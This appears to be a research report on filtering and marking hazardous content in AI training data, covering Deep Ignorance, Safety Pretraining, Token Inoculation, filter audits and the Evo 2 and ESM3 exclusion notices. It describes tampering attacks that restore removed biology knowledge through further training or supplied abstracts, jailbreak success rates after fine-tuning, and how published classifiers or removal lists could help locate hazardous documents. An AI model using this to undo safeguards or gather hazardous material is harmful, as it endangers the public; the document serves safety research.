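| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

The filtered models did no better than chance, or barely better, when they rated each answer separately. On the multiple-choice version they stayed nine or ten points above chance, perhaps because some questions still give away the answer.

O'Brien and colleagues report no observed loss of unrelated abilities. That is nearly accurate for the weak filter but slightly overstated for the strong one, whose model lost 1.7 points on MMLU. EleutherAI acknowledges slight regressions there in its blog post about the work, *Deep Ignorance*. The weak filter's apparent gain of 1.8 points in the general average is probably not real, because nearly all of it comes from one reading test, on which even the unfiltered model's score fell by 16 points during the last stage of training. The four tests detected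 little loss from filtering, but tests this broad would probably miss a gap in a narrow area of medicine or public health.

The main claim of Deep Ignorance is that filtering makes a model harder to tamper with. Most safeguards that developers add to a finished open-weight model fail within a few hundred steps of further training. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens from WMDP's papers. The proxy scores rose but stayed below those of the unfiltered model. For comparison, they tested circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a finished model's internal processing of a chosen subject. It failed after a little training on the papers, and also after training on ordinary encyclopedia text with no specialist biology, from which the filtered models learned nothing relevant.

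EleutherAI calls a model tamper-resistant if its proxy score stays below the unfiltered model's after tampering. It doesn't expect filtering to withstand unlimited training on good data. The attack was small in absolute terms, taking about 17 hours on two processors, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands more.

The experiment was also limited in scale. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the models could answer half of the original WMDP questions, so they are weaker than other open models of their size. A more capable model might infer some of the missing knowledge from the general biology it still has. The researchers leave the effect of scale to future work.

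Filtering fails when somebody supplies the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions with the help of a language model, each based on the abstract of one of WMDP's papers. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstract, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when given it. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model largely prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied the abstract.

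O'Brien and colleagues add in a footnote that a model which has to look things up probably offers little extra help, because a person could use the same search tool directly. This is reasonable for a chatbot that repeats what it finds, but much less reassuring for a system that can plan and carry out long technical tasks with the material. They also suggest a constructive use for the same weakness. A company that keeps its model's weights private could train the model on filtered data and connect it to a database of sensitive documents only for trusted users, in effect applying managed access to the knowledge instead of the model.

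O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching filtered models false biology, using deliberately corrupted versions of WMDP's papers, in the hope that wrong beliefs would be harder to correct than ignorance. The models' proxy scores often went up. The researchers suspect that the false papers made the models familiar enough with the vocabulary to guess better. If so, a higher multiple-choice score doesn't necessarily show that a model knows more biology.

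The researchers also tested models that another group had trained on data filtered for toxic text. These models did not consistently resist tampering better than models trained on unfiltered data. The researchers speculate that this is because a model can learn precise technical facts only from the few documents that contain them, but can pick up rudeness or a willingness to comply with harmful requests from text of almost any kind. If so, removing documents works better for technical knowledge than for offensive language, which some developers mark in the training text instead of removing.

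### What EleutherAI published and what it withheld

EleutherAI says it could be "relatively transparent" about its data because the knowledge it filtered out is only a proxy for something dangerous. As of March 2026, its *Deep Ignorance* collection on Hugging Face held most of the project's output.

| Item | Availability |
|---|---|
| 18 trained models, most with copies saved during training | Public |
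| Unfiltered main corpus, about 410 million documents | Public |
| Unfiltered final selection, about 89 million documents | Public |
| Corrected versions of WMDP's questions | Public |
| Code for filtering and evaluation | Public, in a separate repository |
| Keyword list | The paper prints a random sample of 100 terms; the full list is not in the collection |
| Trained classifier | Not in the collection |
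| WMDP's biology papers | Registered users only, from WMDP's makers |
| Filtered corpora and removed documents | Withheld |

O'Brien and colleagues explain the last row in one sentence, saying that "in an abundance of caution" they do not release their "dataset of filtered pretraining data". The phrase could mean either the documents they removed or the corpus that remained. Releasing either would expose the removed documents, because anyone with the remaining corpus could compare it with the public original. LAION padded its removals to make such a comparison less informative, while EleutherAI prevented it by never publishing a cleaned version.

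Other developers who want to train a model on the cleaned corpus can't download it and have to run a filter instead. Auditors who want to know what the filter removed have only the handful of examples in the paper. Outsiders can test the models thoroughly, and EleutherAI invites them to look for attacks that work better than its own, but they can't check whether the filter removed what it was supposed to.

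The collection does not show whether the full keyword list and the classifier are public elsewhere. The public code might include them, or it might only show how to apply a list and classifier that the user supplies. If both are public, anyone with enough computing power can regenerate the removed documents exactly, so withholding those documents achieves very little. Otherwise, an outsider must first build a similar filter, which will produce a similar but not identical set of documents.

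A similar set is enough for someone searching for hazardous material, but not for an auditor or a team trying to rebuild one of the training sets. So withholding the exact components while describing the method may hinder auditors more than searchers. Describing the method in less detail would correct this imbalance, but it would also stop other developers from copying a safeguard that seems to work.

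### How much the removed documents would give away

The main corpus holds 409,935,485 documents, and the strong filter removed 8.42% of them, or about 34.5 million. When O'Brien and colleagues tried the keyword list on labelled documents, it caught about 98% of those with proxy knowledge. The formula for enrichment then gives

0.98 × 410 million ÷ 34.5 million ≈ 11.6

so proxy documents would be nearly 12 times as dense among the removed documents as in the whole corpus.

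The 98% was measured on a set of labelled documents. Most of them came from the same collection of papers as the keywords, or were rewritten versions of those papers. The rest were web documents that the list had already flagged, so it could not have missed them. O'Brien and colleagues say that labelling enough of that corpus to measure the list's performance on it would have been too much work. Nobody knows how many relevant web pages the list missed because their wording differs from the keywords.

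This uncertainty does not change the conclusion, because the enrichment can be at most 11.9 regardless of how much the list caught. If the list missed half of the relevant documents, the enrichment would be about 6. The same maximum applies to any narrower category, including documents that are actually hazardous.

The language model that labelled the set classified 8,538 of its 74,865 flagged web documents, or 11%, as containing proxy knowledge. If that sample is typical of what the list flags, roughly one removed document in nine contains proxy knowledge, compared with about one in a hundred in the corpus as a whole. Proxy knowledge is evidently common enough that someone searching for it would hardly need an index. This index would also be too long to read through, since 34.5 million documents at ten seconds each would take nearly eleven years without a break.

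By this measure EleutherAI was more cautious than LAION, whose cleaned releases allow a comparison with an enrichment of up to 90. But LAION knew which of its removed links were hazardous, whereas no one has examined the 34.5 million documents. A keyword list drawn from harmless papers will also flag dangerous text on the same subjects, if the web corpus contains any. EleutherAI justifies its transparency by pointing out that its proxy data is harmless, so that justification doesn't cover everything the filter caught. This is a better reason for withholding the documents than general caution, though O'Brien and colleagues do not give it.

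The case for withholding also gets stronger as filters improve. EleutherAI trained one model with a much narrower filter, which used the classifier at both stages of training and removed only 0.94% of the main corpus, about 3.9 million documents. Averaged over the two kinds of proxy question, that model scored 33.7%, against 39.7% for the unfiltered model and 29.9% for the strong filter. The narrower filter therefore had about 60% of the strong filter's effect while removing a ninth as many documents from the main corpus. That makes it attractive to developers, and O'Brien and colleagues expect better filters to do better still. But the ceiling on enrichment for the narrower set of removed documents is 106, about nine times the ceiling for the strong filter's set.

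### What it would cost to remake them

The protection EleutherAI gains by withholding the removed documents depends on how hard it is to repeat the filtering. O'Brien and colleagues report that their full filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 high-end graphics processors, or roughly 2,900 processor-hours. If such a processor rents for two or three dollars an hour, the run would cost between $6,000 and $9,000. That price would make many private individuals hesitate, but not a serious organisation.

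The figure is too high for the strong filter's removals, because the classifier needs graphics processors and the strong filter does not use a classifier. Someone with the keyword list could search the corpus on ordinary machines for much less.

In another respect it is too low, because it leaves out the work of making the filter. The hardest part to obtain is the set of labelled papers. O'Brien and colleagues got these from WMDP, as any other registered user can, but anyone WMDP's makers turned away would have to select papers independently. Much of the protection for EleutherAI's removed documents therefore depends on a registration system that another group runs.

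Developers who want to use the filter for its intended purpose need the same computation. O'Brien and colleagues estimate it at under 1% of the computation needed to train a model, counted in arithmetic operations on graphics processors. But filtering used about 18% as many processor-hours as one training run, which took 15,600. That is still manageable for a company training a large model, since filtering would be a smaller share of the total. The added time would matter more to a university group, which would benefit most from a cleaned corpus it could download.

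### Good data as the attacker's bottleneck

A large collection of relevant text, ready for training, is useful to someone who wants to put knowledge back into a filtered model, because they can train the model on it without reading each document themselves.

O'Brien and colleagues think that such text may become the "key bottleneck" for attackers. Computing power is a weak obstacle, since extending further training costs little once somebody knows how to do it, but good data is harder to get. They cite the $200,000 that WMDP cost, and infer that a comparable collection might cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require considerable expert help. A collection of hazardous documents could be harder still to assemble, because fewer people have the necessary knowledge. The version of *Deep Ignorance* published at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, keeps the argument (O'Brien, Casper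 and colleagues, 2026).

Their experiment gives it some support. The attack used thousands of papers that experts had chosen for relevance, from the same collection that WMDP's makers drew on for their questions. Even so, the filtered models fell short of the unfiltered one. An attacker with a worse collection would presumably have had less success.

The $200,000 is a shaky basis for the estimate, though. It paid for questions as well as papers, in other subjects as well as biology, and for deciding what to include. Selecting more documents that resemble an existing set is far cheaper, as EleutherAI's filter shows. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that nobody understands well how the effort spent on a collection relates to how much a model learns from it. Their experiment with supplied abstracts also suggests a cheaper route than training. If a model needs only one relevant passage to answer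 a question, the attacker's difficulty is finding that passage, and any kind of index helps with that.

If good data is the bottleneck, that is a reason not to publish collections like WMDP's papers openly, even when every paper is public and individually harmless. An attacker who has the collection can skip selecting the papers, which is the step that is hardest to buy. The argument is weaker for EleutherAI's removed documents, because eight out of nine are probably irrelevant and an attacker would have to sort them again. The documents removed by a narrower filter would be closer to what an attacker needs.

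This matters little for the models EleutherAI has released so far, because anyone who wants a model with the proxy knowledge can download the unfiltered baseline, and better models are freely available elsewhere. The withheld documents would be more valuable to someone working with a powerful open-weight model whose developer had filtered its data in the same way and published no unfiltered version.

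Closing off such collections completely would also have prevented this research, since O'Brien and colleagues needed WMDP's papers both to build the filter and to attack it. The people with a good reason to examine the removed documents are researchers who want to measure what the filter missed and developers who want to improve it, and they are few and easy to identify. Managed access would let them check the 98% figure against the real corpus without putting 34.5 million unexamined documents on a public server.

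## Open tools and corpora that mark harmful text

EleutherAI withheld the documents its filter removed, which left other developers without a cleaned corpus and auditors without most of the evidence. Some researchers avoid this problem by leaving harmful passages in the training text and marking them, so that a model trains on the passages and also learns which ones are harmful. The marks are still hazard metadata, and some of the tools that produce them are public.

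### Harm scores and tags in Safety Pretraining

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, scored web text for harm and used the scores to decide how to present each document to a model. Their rubric runs from 0, for text suitable for children, to 5, for text such as violent threats or promotion of illegal acts. GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial language model, applied the rubric to a sample of documents and gave a short reason for each score. The researchers trained a classifier on about 10,000 labelled examples and had another language model apply the rubric directly. They gave each document in the full corpus the higher of the two scores, because they considered a missed harmful document worse than a false alarm.

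Language models then rewrote documents with scores of 1 to 3 as lessons, podcasts or parent-child conversations that explained why the subject was sensitive. They turned documents with scores of 4 or 5 into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, then turned those dialogues into short moral essays.

The tag is a special token, a symbol that doesn't occur in ordinary text. Maini and colleagues inserted it at random positions in unsafe passages, at a rate of 5% of the passage's length, and never in safe ones. A model trained this way tends to predict the tag when its own output is turning harmful. At each step of an answer, a search program compares several continuations, drops the half most likely to produce the tag next, and keeps the most probable of the rest.

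To test their 1.7-billion-parameter models, the researchers trained each one a little further on harmless maths problems, which tends to weaken safety training. They then counted how many harmful requests each model complied with.

| Training data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| The same, plus rewritten text | 33.6% |
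| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral essays | 20.0% |
| The same, plus the tag | 8.4% |

The tag more than halved the success rate, but only when it was used during pretraining. When the researchers introduced it during fine-tuning instead, about 30% of requests succeeded. The changes to the data had little effect on general ability, and the average score on nine standard tests stayed between 42.7% and 43.5%.

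Training on only the cleanest text made the model slightly easier to misuse. Maini and colleagues infer that a model that has never seen harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it. They measured whether the model would agree to harmful requests, while the Deep Ignorance results concerned technical knowledge, so the findings don't conflict. A model this small can agree to give dangerous instructions without knowing any.

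"Safety Pretraining" released almost everything: the classifier, the model, the refusals, the moral essays and about 100 billion tokens of rewritten text. The paper also includes the rubric and proposes a "data safety report card" for other datasets, which gives the distribution of harm scores and the frequency of harmful phrases in 14 categories. A report card contains only aggregate figures, so it does not identify individual documents. But the source corpus, FineWeb, is public, and anyone can run the released classifier on it to score each document. Publishing the classifier therefore reveals much the same information as publishing the scores, though the user has to pay for the computation.

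### A token that only the provider can supply

Maini and colleagues trained their model to avoid the tag. In Token Inoculation, a method from the Korean company NAVER, the model learns to give hazardous answers only after a special token, which the provider never supplies. *Mark, Don't Erase* (Lee, Han and Yun, 2026) argues that a model refuses more precisely if it has learned about the content it is meant to refuse.

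The experiment started with finished models and 5,000 of WMDP's biology papers. A program scored each sentence by how closely its wording resembled hazardous rather than benign passages, and put the token before the highest-scoring 40.5% of sentences. After training on these papers, the models were trained on 2,000 questions with the token before the hazardous answer, and on 500 of the same questions with a refusal and no token.

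The largest Qwen2.5 model that Lee and colleagues tested, with 14 billion parameters, initially answered 79.2% of WMDP's biology questions correctly. Token Inoculation reduced this to 17.9%, while the model's score on general knowledge and ordinary biology fell only from 79.7% to 74.2%. Training on refusals alone reduced the WMDP score further, to 1.9%, but cut the general score to 47.9%. RMU, a method that edits a finished model's weights to disrupt chosen knowledge, came closer to Token Inoculation's results, with 22.9% on WMDP and 72.7% on the general score.

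Not all the models did as well as this one, though the paper's abstract suggests they did. Llama 3.1-8B still answered 30.2% of the hazardous questions and kept only 78% of its general score. When the Qwen model had to answer in its own words, it refused 87.9% of the hazardous questions but also 30.1% of ordinary, harmless virology questions. The 30.1% rate is better than the 48.2% after refusal training alone, but it would still frustrate a virology student.

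The marks in the papers account for only part of the effect. On a combined measure of safety and usefulness from 0 to 1, the method scored 0.831 with the marks and 0.701 with fine-tuning alone.

Token Inoculation assumes that users can't access the weights. Users of an open-weight model control which tokens it receives, and the model still contains the hazardous knowledge. Lee and colleagues say that an open release would need further defences on the weights. Their method is therefore an alternative to deletion for a company that serves its model over the internet, but not for a project like EleutherAI's.

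### Labels on single words

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, also remove text, but they label single tokens instead of whole documents. They aimed to remove medical knowledge while preserving the rest of biology. They chose medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject because they could not afford to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities.

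The researchers labelled the text using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into features that people can describe in words. They labelled a word medical if it strongly activated medical features, and also labelled neighbouring words that activated those features weakly. They then trained a much smaller classifier to reproduce these labels across the corpus. The classifier reads the text on both sides of a word, since "virus" may refer to a disease or a computer program. In one version of the filter, the model trained on the corpus could read the medical words but did not learn to predict them, while the stricter version replaced them with a placeholder.

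An unfiltered model could match the performance on medical text of a 1.8-billion-parameter model trained on text with placeholders, using about 1/7,000 of the computation. It needed about 1/30 of the computation to match a model trained on text without the medical documents. Both kinds of filter became more effective as the models grew. This bears on a question Deep Ignorance left open, though the largest model here was much smaller than EleutherAI's.

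Rathi and Radford also found that models trained with placeholders were easier to teach to refuse. These models refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary ones. The test was easy, because the model only had to tell medical questions from general ones, so the result seems to be only weak evidence against the claim that a model must know a subject to refuse it well. Rathi and Radford suggest that the model was separating familiar words from unfamiliar ones. The filtered models struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease, which is closer to the distinction that Lee and colleagues wanted between hazardous biology and ordinary virology. Toxic text is even harder to recognise by familiarity, since most of its words also appear in harmless sentences.

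### What finer labels give away

Labeling smaller pieces of text lets a filter keep more useful material. If one paragraph in an article on farming discusses disease, a filter that works on whole documents must either discard the article or keep that paragraph. Rathi and Radford compared filters that reduced a model's medical ability equally, and the one that worked on single words did less damage to the model's ability in biology.

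Auditors also learn more from labels on phrases than from labels on whole documents. They have to guess why a filter flagged a document, but the reason for flagging a phrase is usually clear, so mistakes are easier to spot. Rathi and Radford print labelled passages in which readers can see that the labels are mostly sensible but noisy.

Finer labels make the harmful part of a document easier to find. Suppose a 2,000-word document contains 100 hazardous words. A document-level label leads a searcher to the document, and exact word-level labels reduce the remaining reading by a factor of 20. That may save a person only a few minutes per document, but it matters more to somebody collecting text to train a model, who can use the labels to trim each document automatically.

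Marking sentences helps little if most of a document is already relevant. Lee and colleagues marked 40.5% of the sentences in the papers they labeled, so keeping only the marked sentences could make hazardous sentences at most about 2.5 times as frequent. WMDP's experts had already done most of the selection by choosing the papers.

A publisher who shared a corpus filtered this way would face a worse version of LAION's problem. If the original is public, the placeholders show exactly which words the filter removed. The publisher could hide these removals among harmless ones, as LAION did with its links, but would then lose much of the useful text that the finer filter was meant to save.

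Publishing only document labels may not prevent others from producing word labels. Rathi and Radford trained word classifiers on labels for whole documents or sentences, and these were only slightly worse than classifiers trained on word labels. In medicine, at least, someone with document or sentence labels can label individual words without much expert help. This may be harder in a narrow, dangerous subject with few examples.

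### Classifiers as search tools

Unlike a label, a classifier also works on text its makers never saw, including private collections and pages written after its release. Maini and colleagues added toxic posts from other sources to their classifier's training data so that it would work beyond FineWeb, and they hope it will become a standard tool for cleaning corpora.

The publisher of a scoring classifier can't work out the maximum enrichment, as the publisher of a fixed set of labels can, because the user chooses the corpus and the cut-off. If the user reads only the top-scoring 0.01% of documents, the maximum is 10,000-fold. The actual enrichment depends on how well the classifier ranks the very worst documents, but Maini and colleagues optimised theirs instead to miss as little harmful text as possible.

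Even so, their classifier probably reveals little. Anyone with access to a commercial language model can apply the published rubric to a few thousand documents and train a similar classifier. The rubric also mixes many kinds of harm, so a high score may indicate slurs or reckless financial advice as easily as instructions for violence. A classifier trained on papers that experts chose on one dangerous subject, like the one in Deep Ignorance, is riskier to publish because its target is narrower and its training labels are harder to replace.

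### Filters as tools for censorship

Hazard tools could also harm people who have no interest in weapons. Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue in *Position* that methods for making AI systems safe can also be used for censorship. A developer can keep bomb-making instructions out of a model, and a government can use the same techniques to keep out historical events or political opinions. Filtering the training data is the most expensive way to do this, because it means training a model from scratch. It is also the most thorough, because the model can't repeat information that wasn't in its training data unless somebody supplies it later.

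Much of their evidence comes from China. They cite a 2024 *Financial Times* report that Chinese companies remove "problematic" information from training data and compile keyword lists based on the state's "core socialist values". The Chinese regulator reportedly also expects each developer to have 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that its model must refuse, about half on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Their main American example is Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, which began to promote some of his political views after changes that apparently involved only its system prompt.

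These cases are good evidence that governments and companies use such methods to control political content, but not that publishing the methods made much difference. The Chinese companies drew up their own lists to fit their government's rules, and a published list of slurs or biological terms would not have helped them. Published research may still offer a censor better techniques. The word filter that Rathi and Radford describe would suit a censor well, since a model could lose a single subject and otherwise seem normal. Ball and Hackemann do not report any censor using it.

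Neither they nor the technical papers discussed here document anyone reusing a published harm label, score or classifier to censor lawful speech or find dangerous text. This is only weak reassurance, because running a downloaded classifier on a private computer leaves no public trace.

Some published tools for marking harmful text already mark political text too. Under Maini and colleagues' rubric, a brief mention of political or religious beliefs is enough for a score of 2, and a worked example in favour of overthrowing a corrupt government gets a 4. Qwen3Guard, which the Chinese company Alibaba released to screen user prompts and chatbot answers, has a category for politically sensitive topics that a censor could use unchanged.

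Ball and Hackemann do not want alignment research to stop. They acknowledge the objection that governments can censor AI without it, for instance by banning foreign models. They first recommend that developers disclose their policies, methods and data, at least to independent auditors. A state that censors its own models will not cooperate, so they also call for tests that can detect suppressed information using only a model's answers.

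### What audits of open filters found

Audits have repeatedly found bias in public filters. Hong and colleagues describe earlier work showing that the word list used to filter C4, a large web corpus, was more likely to remove text mentioning marginalised groups. C4's makers had released both filtered and unfiltered versions, so outsiders could inspect what was removed.

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran seven filters on five samples of web pages that together mentioned well over half a million people. A filter using C4's list of sexual terms removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. A classifier of toxic text removed 0.9% and 0.3%, respectively. But Perspective, another toxicity classifier, removed mentions of both groups at almost the same rate, and two filters for writing quality removed more mentions of men.

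A later audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), compared four training-data filters with three guardrails, the programs that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs. The researchers first collected sentences that at least one filter had flagged. The sexual-terms list was responsible for 76.8% of those that mentioned transgender people, against 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. Two linguistics students then judged a sample of 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters had flagged. The researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the tools disagreed, so this figure is not a general error rate, and two students are a small panel.

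The four filters also missed material. Of 257,210 sentences that none of them flagged, each guardrail classified between 3,921 and 10,800 as unsafe. Many of these concerned privacy or copyright, which the filters were not built to detect, and some concerned weapons. A toxicity filter with gaps like these would be a poor tool for finding weapons material.

The classifiers that Maini and colleagues tested also made errors. One language model gave a score of 4 to an article about a student's robotic sunglasses, citing self-harm and radiation. Another flagged a page of Christmas worksheets for small children for illegal activity. The combination they finally used still gave too many harmless documents a score above 0. The researchers reported these mistakes themselves, but because they published the rubric and the classifier, outsiders can look for more.

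Stranisci and Hardmeier know of few attempts to correct the biases that earlier audits revealed. They surveyed 55 technical reports and found that most developers had not released the programs they used to filter their data, so auditors have fewer filters to examine. Google's report on its Gemma models, for example, describes the harm filter only as a mixture of heuristics and classifiers, which is too vague for outsiders to repeat these tests on it.

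## Evo 2 and ESM3: biological models that announce what they left out

A developer can keep a list of removed items private and still tell outsiders what kind of material is missing. The developers of two biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, did this in exclusion notices. They said they had left out certain data, mainly about viruses, because a model trained on it might help someone design a dangerous virus. Other researchers have since tested the effect of the exclusions and used the results to argue for new policies.

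### What the models learn from sequences

DNA is a long chain of four kinds of chemical units, which biologists write as letters. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that learned to predict the next letter in trillions of letters of DNA, much as a chatbot's underlying model learns to predict the next word. *Nature* published the peer-reviewed version in 2026.

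To predict well, the model has to learn patterns left by natural selection. Organisms with a mutation that breaks an essential gene tend to die out, so such mutations are rare in the data and the model gives them a low probability. In species across the tree of life, Evo 2 rated changes at the start of a gene as unlikely, although its training data did not mark where genes begin. A researcher can use these probabilities to estimate whether a mutation is harmful, or have the model write new DNA.

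A protein is a chain of amino acids, usually folded into a particular shape. The company EvolutionaryScale trained its model ESM3 to fill in hidden parts of a protein's sequence, structure and function. A designer can therefore give it part of a protein and ask for the rest. EvolutionaryScale's paper *ESM3* describes a fluorescent protein made this way, whose sequence is only 58% similar to that of the closest known fluorescent protein. The company found it by testing two batches of 96 candidates in the laboratory.

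Models like Evo 2 and ESM3 tend to do badly on kinds of sequence they have rarely seen. Both developers relied on this when they removed training data, as O'Brien and colleagues did with text.

### What the developers disclosed

Brixi and colleagues excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which are organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including humans, other animals, plants and fungi. They kept bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria. The excluded category is broad but has a clear boundary. NVIDIA, which helped develop Evo 2, shortened the notice to "Viruses of Eukaryotes excluded" in a table of features.

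EvolutionaryScale's *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1* is less exact about what was excluded. The company removed "data related to viruses" and "some proteins" from organisms on a public US government list of regulated pathogens and toxins. It also filtered harmful keywords from the part of the model that describes a protein's function. The card does not list the proteins or keywords, and it leaves unclear whether the excluded viruses include those that infect bacteria.

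| | ESM3 | Evo 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded category | Virus-related data and some proteins from listed organisms, in the open version | Genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes |
| List of excluded items | Not published | Not published |
| Weights | Small version downloadable for non-commercial use; largest offered through an online service | Downloadable under an open-source licence |
| Training data | Source databases named | Full dataset published |
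| Evidence of an effect | Versions trained with and without the excluded data | Tests of the released model on the excluded class |

The largest ESM3 model has 98 billion parameters. The open version has 1.4 billion, and anyone who logs in and accepts EvolutionaryScale's conditions can download it. Biohub now offers the code, weights and online service for *ESM3*.

Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model*, name the databases they used for ESM3 and the release of each. This would help another team build a similar dataset, but the totals on the model card do not show how much the safety filter removed. The card lists 771 billion training tokens, the same figure Brixi and colleagues list for the largest ESM3, but Hayes and colleagues say they trained the open version on 300 billion. The card's total therefore seems to describe the data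 for the whole family of models, possibly before any filtering.

### The measured loss

ESM3's developers compared two versions of the model, one trained with the potentially concerning viral data and one without it. They used each version to predict how mutations affect proteins and checked the predictions against existing laboratory measurements. According to Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations* (2024), removing the data made the model worse at viral proteins without unduly harming its performance on others. Because the versions differed in their data, the comparison is good evidence that removing the viral data caused the decline.

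Brixi and colleagues ran three kinds of test on Evo 2. The first measured perplexity, which shows how poorly a model predicts a sequence. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the letter that actually appears at position i, then over n letters

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Evo 2's perplexity was high on viruses that infect eukaryotes. A model that was always certain and right would have a perplexity of 1, and one that gave all four DNA letters an equal chance would have a perplexity of 4. In the second test, Evo 2's probabilities did not correlate with the measured effects of mutations in proteins from human viruses. The researchers then tried to make it produce such proteins, and the results matched real ones about as well as random guesses.

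These results show that the released model is weak on the excluded class, but they are weaker evidence about the cause. Brixi and colleagues report no version of Evo 2 trained on the excluded viruses, so some of the weakness could be because viral genomes are hard to predict. The ESM3 comparison makes it likely that the missing data was a large part of the cause.

### What outsiders did with the notices

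An auditor can search Evo 2's published training data for the class of sequences that its developers say they removed. This is a stronger check than anyone can make on EleutherAI's filtered corpus, which is private. An outsider can test the open ESM3 model, but a poor score on viral proteins is only indirect evidence about its training data. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security wants better tools for verifying developers' claims about what they excluded. It also recommends that the makers of similar models run the viral protein test, since the laboratory data already exists and developers know how to use such benchmarks.

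Policy papers have also cited the two exclusions as evidence. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) cite both to support Biosecurity Data Levels, a proposal to label pathogen data by risk. *The time window before biological AI spreads* takes Evo 2 as proof that the choice of training data shapes what a model can do, and warns that outsiders cannot easily judge models trained on secret or state-controlled data. Two models are limited evidence for general rules, but there would be even less if their developers had not disclosed the exclusions.

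Some uses of the exclusion notice had little to do with safety. *Near-Lossless Model Compression Enables Longer Context Inference in DNA Large Language Models* (2025) describes a way to reduce Evo 2's memory use. The researchers needed sequences unlike anything in the model's training data, and they used the notice to learn what that data left out.

They also misreported the notice, writing that the training data contains no viral genomes, although it includes those of bacteriophages. *The time window before biological AI spreads* makes the opposite mistake and mentions only the exclusion of viruses that can infect human cells. Both errors matter to someone deciding what to trust Evo 2 with. A developer could prevent many such errors by stating what remains in the data next to what is missing, which would reveal nothing dangerous.

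Open weights also let other researchers build defensive tools. *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (2026) applies the model to DNA from mixed samples. Its authors relied on a fully open model but kept their own code and data private, and they offer access after a review.

### What a notice gives away

An exclusion notice creates an attention hazard, and it might also help a malicious reader repair the model. The second concern is realistic. Brixi and colleagues warned that additional training might get around their exclusion, and Bloomfield and colleagues report that further training on public data can restore part of the excluded ability.

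Leaving the exclusions unannounced would have hidden very little, though. Anyone who has a model's weights can test it on different kinds of sequence and see where it does badly, and a person who wanted help with viruses would discover the problem at the first attempt. Evo 2's published dataset also shows the gap. The developers could have concealed their reason for leaving the viruses out, but experts had already raised the risk of misuse after the first Evo model, and most people know that human viruses can be dangerous.

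The excluded sequences were also public before either team trained its model, and they would have stayed in their source databases whether or not the teams named the category they left out. Unpublished data would be different, because a thief could learn from a notice about a private collection that it exists and who holds it.

A secret exclusion would also mislead honest users. Evo 2 still produces a probability for a mutation in a human virus, but these probabilities have no relation to the measured effects. A vaccine researcher who did not know about the exclusion could mistake them for predictions. EvolutionaryScale says that BioNTech and InstaDeep used an earlier ESM model to flag worrying variants during the Covid-19 pandemic, so researchers have good reason to try such models on viruses. In a *New York Times* article, Zimmer (2026) quotes a scientist named Crook on how much science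 depends on viruses as tools, for example to carry genes into patients' cells. The exclusion hinders this work, but the notice at least lets researchers choose another model.

Hiding what was left out of the training data might help slightly more when people can use a model only through an online service, because the provider can limit how much they test it. But these users also can't retrain the model without its weights, so knowing what was left out is less useful to them.

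### A category compared with a list

The case for secrecy is weak for notices as broad as these two, but a list of the excluded items could reveal much more, as the enrichment formula shows. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a public archive holds 10 million sequences, one million of them belong to an excluded category, and only 500 would be of real use to an attacker. A notice that names the category lets a searcher ignore nine-tenths of the archive, which makes the useful sequences at most 10 times as dense in what remains. If experts had picked out the 500 and the developer published that list, the useful sequences would be 20,000 times as dense in the list as in the archive.

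The effort needed to replicate each differs just as much. A biology student could think of "viruses that infect humans and other eukaryotes" in a minute, but choosing the 500 sequences would take expert judgement.

Evo 2's developers published their cleaned dataset, so someone could compare it with the public sources to see what is missing. LAION had to pad its removals with other links because a comparison would otherwise have exposed a precise selection of illegal ones. Brixi and colleagues removed a whole category of viruses, and they also dropped near-duplicate genomes and poor-quality sequences for ordinary technical reasons. A comparison would reveal the broad category mixed with these other removals, but not which viruses caused the most concern.

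EvolutionaryScale had a better reason to withhold its list of removed proteins. It removed only "some" proteins from the organisms on the government list, so a person or a rule must have selected them. Publishing the list would show readers which proteins the company considered most worth removing. Without it, outsiders cannot judge whether the company chose well, but a few approved reviewers could do so under managed access.

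Naming a very narrow category of excluded data can reveal as much as listing the data. If a developer found that some obscure and apparently harmless kind of data gave a model a dangerous ability, naming that data in a notice would disclose the discovery. Neither the ESM3 notice nor the Evo 2 notice is nearly that specific.

### How many biological models document a safeguard

Few biological models come with this kind of notice. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* describes the Evo series as one of "only a handful" of biological design tools with such safeguards.

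Epoch AI's 2026 paper *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models released since September 2024 and reports a documented safeguard for 3.2% of them. More than half of the models with safeguards were frontier language models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots. Among the other models, 1.4% had a documented safeguard.

These percentages imply that about 17 specialised biological models had a safeguard and about six of those filtered their training data. By contrast, 46% of all models in the survey shared their training data and 23% released their weights. Only 2.5% had a documented risk assessment.

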